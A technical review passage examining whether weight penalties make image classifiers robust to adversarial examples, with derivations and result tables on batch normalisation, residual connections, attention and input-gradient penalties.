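A weight penalty can directly limit a network's sensitivity only if the size of the weights affects the outputs. Weight size has this effect in linear classifiers and plain ReLU networks, but most modern image classifiers contain normalisation layers that largely cancel it. Residual connections and attention also change how weight size relates to sensitivity. Results from one architecture therefore don't reliably predict results for another.

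### Weight decay before batch normalisation

A batch-normalised unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, subtracts the average $\mu$ of that sum over a batch of images, and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$. It then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. Multiplying the weights $w$ by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the sum, its average and its standard deviation by $\alpha$ as well, so

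$$\gamma\,\frac{\alpha\,w\cdot x-\alpha\mu}{\alpha\sigma}+\beta=\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta .$$

When weights followed by batch normalisation shrink, the output and its slope with respect to the input, $\gamma w/\sigma$, stay the same. An attacker would therefore find the same gradients and the same adversarial images. L1 and group lasso penalties have this problem too, because training can make them as small as needed without changing any prediction.

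van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that an L2 penalty on such layers acts only through the learning rate. Because each step turns a shorter weight vector further, a learning rate of $\eta$ has the same effect as $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$ would have on a vector of length 1. Late in training, growth and decay balance when $\lVert w\rVert^4$ is proportional to $\eta/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. This gives

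$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\propto\sqrt{\eta\lambda} .$$

The paper prints $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, which does not follow from its own formulas. By the corrected formula, raising the decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005, which made Pang and colleagues' networks more robust, would eventually multiply the effective learning rate by $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, tested the learning-rate explanation on CIFAR-100 with ResNet32, a residual network with batch normalisation. Weight decay raised its clean accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7%. They then trained the network without decay, but after each epoch they rescaled the weights of every normalised layer to the norm they had reached with decay. This rescaling does not change the network's predictions, but using it during training recovered almost all of the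 gain. Decay on the last layer, the only one without batch normalisation, made little difference. These results concern clean accuracy, so it is only an inference that the learning rate also explains the gains in robustness.

Weight decay can affect the input gradient more directly in networks without batch normalisation. Zhang and colleagues measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the pixels. With ordinary gradient descent, decay halved this norm in VGG16 and cut it by 38% in ResNet32. With K-FAC, an optimiser that adjusts its steps to estimates of curvature, the reductions were 68% and 83%. But in a ReLU network without biases, the logits equal the Jacobian multiplied by the image, so a smaller norm may partly reflect smaller logits, which do not by themselves add robustness.

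### Batch normalisation and adversarial vulnerability

Batch normalisation could make a network easier to attack by increasing the slope $\gamma w/\sigma$. If the images vary little in the direction a unit responds to, $\sigma$ is small and the slope is large. With $\gamma=1$, two weight vectors of length 1 have slopes of 1 and 10 if their features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, but an L2 penalty is the same for both.

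In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) trained networks with and without batch normalisation and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. They also tested networks that others had trained on ImageNet. The $L_\infty$ budgets were small, about 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network and data | Clean, without | Clean, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
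|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| VGG16, ImageNet (top five guesses) | 90.4% | 91.5% | 32.8% | 22.0% |

Batch normalisation improved clean accuracy and reduced robust accuracy in every row. The wide residual network labelled as having no batch normalisation still had one batch normalisation layer, so the true difference is probably larger than that row shows.

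Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found the same pattern with three other kinds of normalisation, which use averages within a single image instead of across a batch. In all seven combinations of network and dataset they compared, every normalised version was less robust to PGD with an $L_2$ budget than the version without normalisation. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, layer normalisation, the kind that transformers use, lowered accuracy under attack from 29.2% to 7.2%.

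They also measured how far the input gradient turned when they added a little random noise to an image. It turned more in networks with batch normalisation. This should widen the gap between single-step and iterative attacks, but the reported accuracy figures cover only iterative attacks. Strong weight decay kept the gradient's direction steadier early in training but made it slightly less steady by the end, which is evidence against the idea that decay generally makes networks smoother.

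Galloway and colleagues varied weight decay and batch normalisation together in a fully connected network with two hidden layers. They enlarged the MNIST digits to see whether bigger images made the network more vulnerable. They attacked the network with 100 small gradient steps.

| Image width | Weight decay | Clean, no batch norm | Clean, batch norm | Attacked, no batch norm | Attacked, batch norm |
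|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 pixels | No | 97.95% | 97.88% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| 56 pixels | No | 98.19% | 98.22% | 53.2% | 8.6% |
| 56 pixels | Yes | 97.62% | 96.23% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 pixels | No | 98.27% | 98.28% | 47.6% | 6.1% |
| 84 pixels | Yes | 96.99% | 93.30% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Weight decay made the networks much more robust, even with batch normalisation. This is consistent with the scaling argument, because only one hidden layer was normalised and decay could still act directly on the others. Without decay, larger images made the network easier to fool, but with decay, image size hardly mattered. The attack was rather weak, because each step was a hundredth of the budget, so a pixel could reach the limit only if all 100 steps moved it the same way.

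### Disputes about the cause

Adversarial training can remove the disadvantage of batch normalisation. Benz and colleagues found that batch normalisation had no effect on robustness when a network trained only on attacked images. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that it reduced robustness when ResNet-50 networks trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked ImageNet photographs. At a budget of 8/255, removing it raised accuracy under PGD from 13.6% to 23.6% and clean accuracy from 59.3% to 74.1%. They attribute this to the difficulty of fitting one set of averages to two kinds of images.

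Their replacement subtracts the mean of each row of weights and divides by the row's standard deviation, so multiplying the weights by a constant still leaves the output unchanged. It therefore does not restore the direct effect of weight decay. The comparison also used only one decay coefficient, so it doesn't show whether the best coefficient changes.

Another explanation concerns the decision boundary. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) reports that longer training did not make batch-normalised networks more robust. It suggests that these networks tend towards a boundary with the same margin for every training example, which is less robust than the boundary with the largest worst-case margin. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) instead emphasises how adversarial images shift the averages that batch-normalisation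 layers estimate.

Batch-normalisation layers can also contribute to robustness. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) adversarially fine-tuned only these layers in a network that had learned fragile features on CIFAR-10, which made the network moderately robust. Training only these layers from scratch, with random weights elsewhere, did not work. The learned scales and shifts therefore matter for robustness, and a penalty on the other weights does not limit them.

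### Norm limits in batch-normalised networks

Limiting every layer's spectral norm may not limit the sensitivity of a batch-normalised network. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand et al., 2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix is orthogonal, in which case every spectral norm is 1 and an orthogonality penalty is zero. The growth occurs because batch normalisation divides each feature by its standard deviation across the batch. If a layer computes the difference between two nearly identical features, the result is tiny, but normalisation scales it up to unit variance.

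This is a worst case. Soleymani and colleagues chose the weights and inputs to produce it, and random pairs of nearby inputs showed almost no growth. In the theorem, changing the inputs also changes the batch statistics, whereas an ordinary classifier uses fixed averages from training when it is tested. With fixed averages, the layer only multiplies each feature by $\gamma_i/\sigma_i$ and shifts it, so the product bound applies again with an extra factor for each batch-normalisation layer:

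$$\lVert J(x)\rVert_2\le\prod_l \lVert W_l\rVert_2\;\max_i\frac{|\gamma_{l,i}|}{\sigma_{l,i}} .$$

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that leaving batch normalisation's scaling factors uncontrolled may lose the benefit of limiting the convolutions' norms, and proposes reducing $\gamma$ to control these factors. Removing batch normalisation made the paper's networks more robust but noticeably less accurate on test images.

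### Residual connections

Because the gradient can go around a residual block as well as through it, the plain product of the layers' norms no longer bounds it. If block $l$'s layers can stretch a vector by at most a factor of $s_l$, then for $B$ blocks the bound is

$$\prod_{l=1}^{B}(1+s_l)=1+\sum_l s_l+\sum_{l<k}s_ls_k+\cdots+\prod_{l=1}^{B} s_l .$$

The bound for a residual network is a sum with one term for each route through the network, and only one of those terms is the product of all the norms. Shrinking the weights therefore reduces this bound much less than it reduces the bound for a plain network. In a plain network with ten layers, lowering every $s_l$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the bound from 1 to about 0.001. With ten residual blocks, the same change lowers it from 1,024 to about 58. The residual bound is still 1 when all the block weights are zero.

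Shrinking all the weights by the same factor can change a residual network's predictions, though not those of a plain ReLU network without biases. In a residual network, it weakens paths through many blocks more than paths that skip them. If each block has one layer and all its weights halve, a path through two blocks keeps a quarter of its strength, while the path that skips both keeps all of it. Weight decay can therefore directly change which class has the highest logit, as well as affecting it through the loss.

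In a residual network, moving scale from one block to another changes the function, although layers within the same block can still exchange scale without changing it. This may partly explain why WEISSI affected FGSM and PGD accuracy in opposite directions on a wide residual network but not on VGG16. Batch normalisation inside the blocks removes most of these effects, because its scale parameter $\gamma$ then sets the strength of each path.

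Skip connections seem to matter less for curvature. When Benz and colleagues removed them from a 20-layer network, the steadiness of the input gradient hardly changed. In a 56-layer network, removing them made a large difference early in training but only a small one by the end.

### Attention

Transformers represent each patch of an image by a vector called a token. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the tokens themselves determine the weights in that average. Suppose that each token is a single number and that all the layer's learned weights equal 1. The new value of token $i$ is then

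$$y_i=\sum_j p_{ij}x_j,\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{e^{x_ix_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_ix_k}} .$$

In a ReLU network, the weights alone determine a limit on the slope that holds for every input. Dot-product self-attention has no such limit, because a small change in one token changes how much attention goes to the others, and the effect on the output grows when the others are further apart. For example, for three tokens with values $0$, $s$ and $-s$, the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is $(1+2s^2)/3$. With the same learned weights, this is 1 when $s=1$, 67 when $s=10$ and 6,667 when $s=100$.

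The slope is still finite on real images, since pixel values are bounded and layer normalisation limits the size of the tokens. A weight penalty can also reduce the slope, because attention layers multiply each token by query and key weights before comparing tokens. If both weights equal $a$ in the example, the derivative becomes $(1+2a^2s^2)/3$, so smaller weights make the layer less sensitive. ViT and Swin apply layer normalisation before these weights, so it does not cancel the effect of their size.

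There is little evidence on whether weight-norm regularisation makes transformers harder to attack. Barsbey and colleagues found that group lasso made ViT and Swin less robust, but the penalty concentrated the weights as well as shrinking them. Newhouse and colleagues enforced norm limits while training transformers, but their attack comparison used small fully connected networks.

### Penalising the input gradient instead

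A penalty can also act on the input gradient itself. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin transformer on clean ImageNet photographs to minimise

$$0.8\,L+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{0.225}\,\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert_1,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{4}{255},$$

where 0.225 converts the budget to the scale of the network's inputs. To a first approximation, $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert_1$ on a common scale is how much an FGSM attack raises the loss.

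| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| PGD training, three steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training at 4/255 and took 63% as long per batch. The training recipe already included AdamW with weight decay, so the gradient penalty added robustness that weight decay did not provide. A weight penalty can lower a bound on the gradients for every possible image, but the gradients on real images may remain large. The gradient penalty measures those gradients directly, whatever combination of weights, normalisation and attention produced them.

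The AutoAttack results make it unlikely that the penalty merely masked the gradients. Accuracy under 100 steps of PGD also fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew to 32/255.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that their method did not need the random starting points that FGSM training uses to avoid catastrophic overfitting. One likely reason is that the gradient penalty never evaluates the loss at the perturbed input FGSM produces, so bending the loss surface there would not lower the training objective.

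How well the method works depends heavily on the activation function. The same researchers replaced ReLU in a ResNet-50 with two smooth alternatives, GELU and SiLU, and trained each version with the gradient penalty and with PGD.

| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | PGD training, clean | PGD training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
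| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation added about 23 points under the gradient penalty but only one or two under PGD training. To reduce the penalty, training has to compute how the input gradient changes with the weights. In a ReLU network, that gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and the calculation misses the jumps. Earlier gradient penalties may have performed poorly on ImageNet partly for this reason. The smooth networks also needed an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate.

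Properties of the gradient other than its size also matter. Another Swin network, trained with no penalty on gradient size, reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Its training instead encouraged the gradients of class scores to concentrate on the edges in each image. None of these comparisons includes FGSM, so they do not show how the penalties affect the gap between single-step and iterative attacks.

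### Training stability is a separate question

Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* that weight decay affects fully connected and convolutional networks differently during training. They measured sharpness, the maximum curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights. Under gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, sharpness usually rises to about $2/\eta$ and then fluctuates around that level. In a fully connected network with $\eta=0.02$, a decay coefficient of 0.02 lowered the level from about 100 to about 80. In a convolutional network, decay mainly damped the fluctuations.

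This sharpness is the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input pixels. Rescaling weights between the layers of a ReLU network can change it without changing any adversarial example. The result therefore shows that the effect of weight decay on training depends on the architecture, but not which architecture becomes more robust.

### Results by architecture

The table compares each penalty with no penalty, unless otherwise noted. "Untested" means none of the studies discussed so far gives a result for that combination.

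| Architecture and training | Penalty | Single-step attack | Iterative attack | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two classes | L1 or L2 | Better | Better (equivalent attack) | Galloway and colleagues (2018) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | L2 | Untested | Better, with or without one batch-normalised layer | Galloway and colleagues (2019) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | WEISSI instead of weight decay | Slightly better | Slightly better | Liu and colleagues |
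| VGG16 without normalisation | WEISSI instead of weight decay | No clear change | No clear change | Liu and colleagues |
| Wide residual network without normalisation | WEISSI instead of weight decay | Better | Worse at a budget of 0.01, slightly better at 0.03 | Liu and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | L1, L2 or spectral limit | Untested | Better at 4/255 | Kanai and colleagues |
| Four convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | Strong weight decay | Untested | Worse | Liang and Huang |
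| Wide residual network, PGD training | Weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0001 | Untested | Better | Pang and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, FGSM training at 16/255 | L2 | Untested | Collapse still occurred | Zhao and colleagues |
| ViT and Swin | Strong group lasso | Untested | Worse | Barsbey and colleagues |
| ViT and Swin | Weight decay alone | Untested | Untested | None |
| Swin | Input-gradient penalty | Untested | Much better | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
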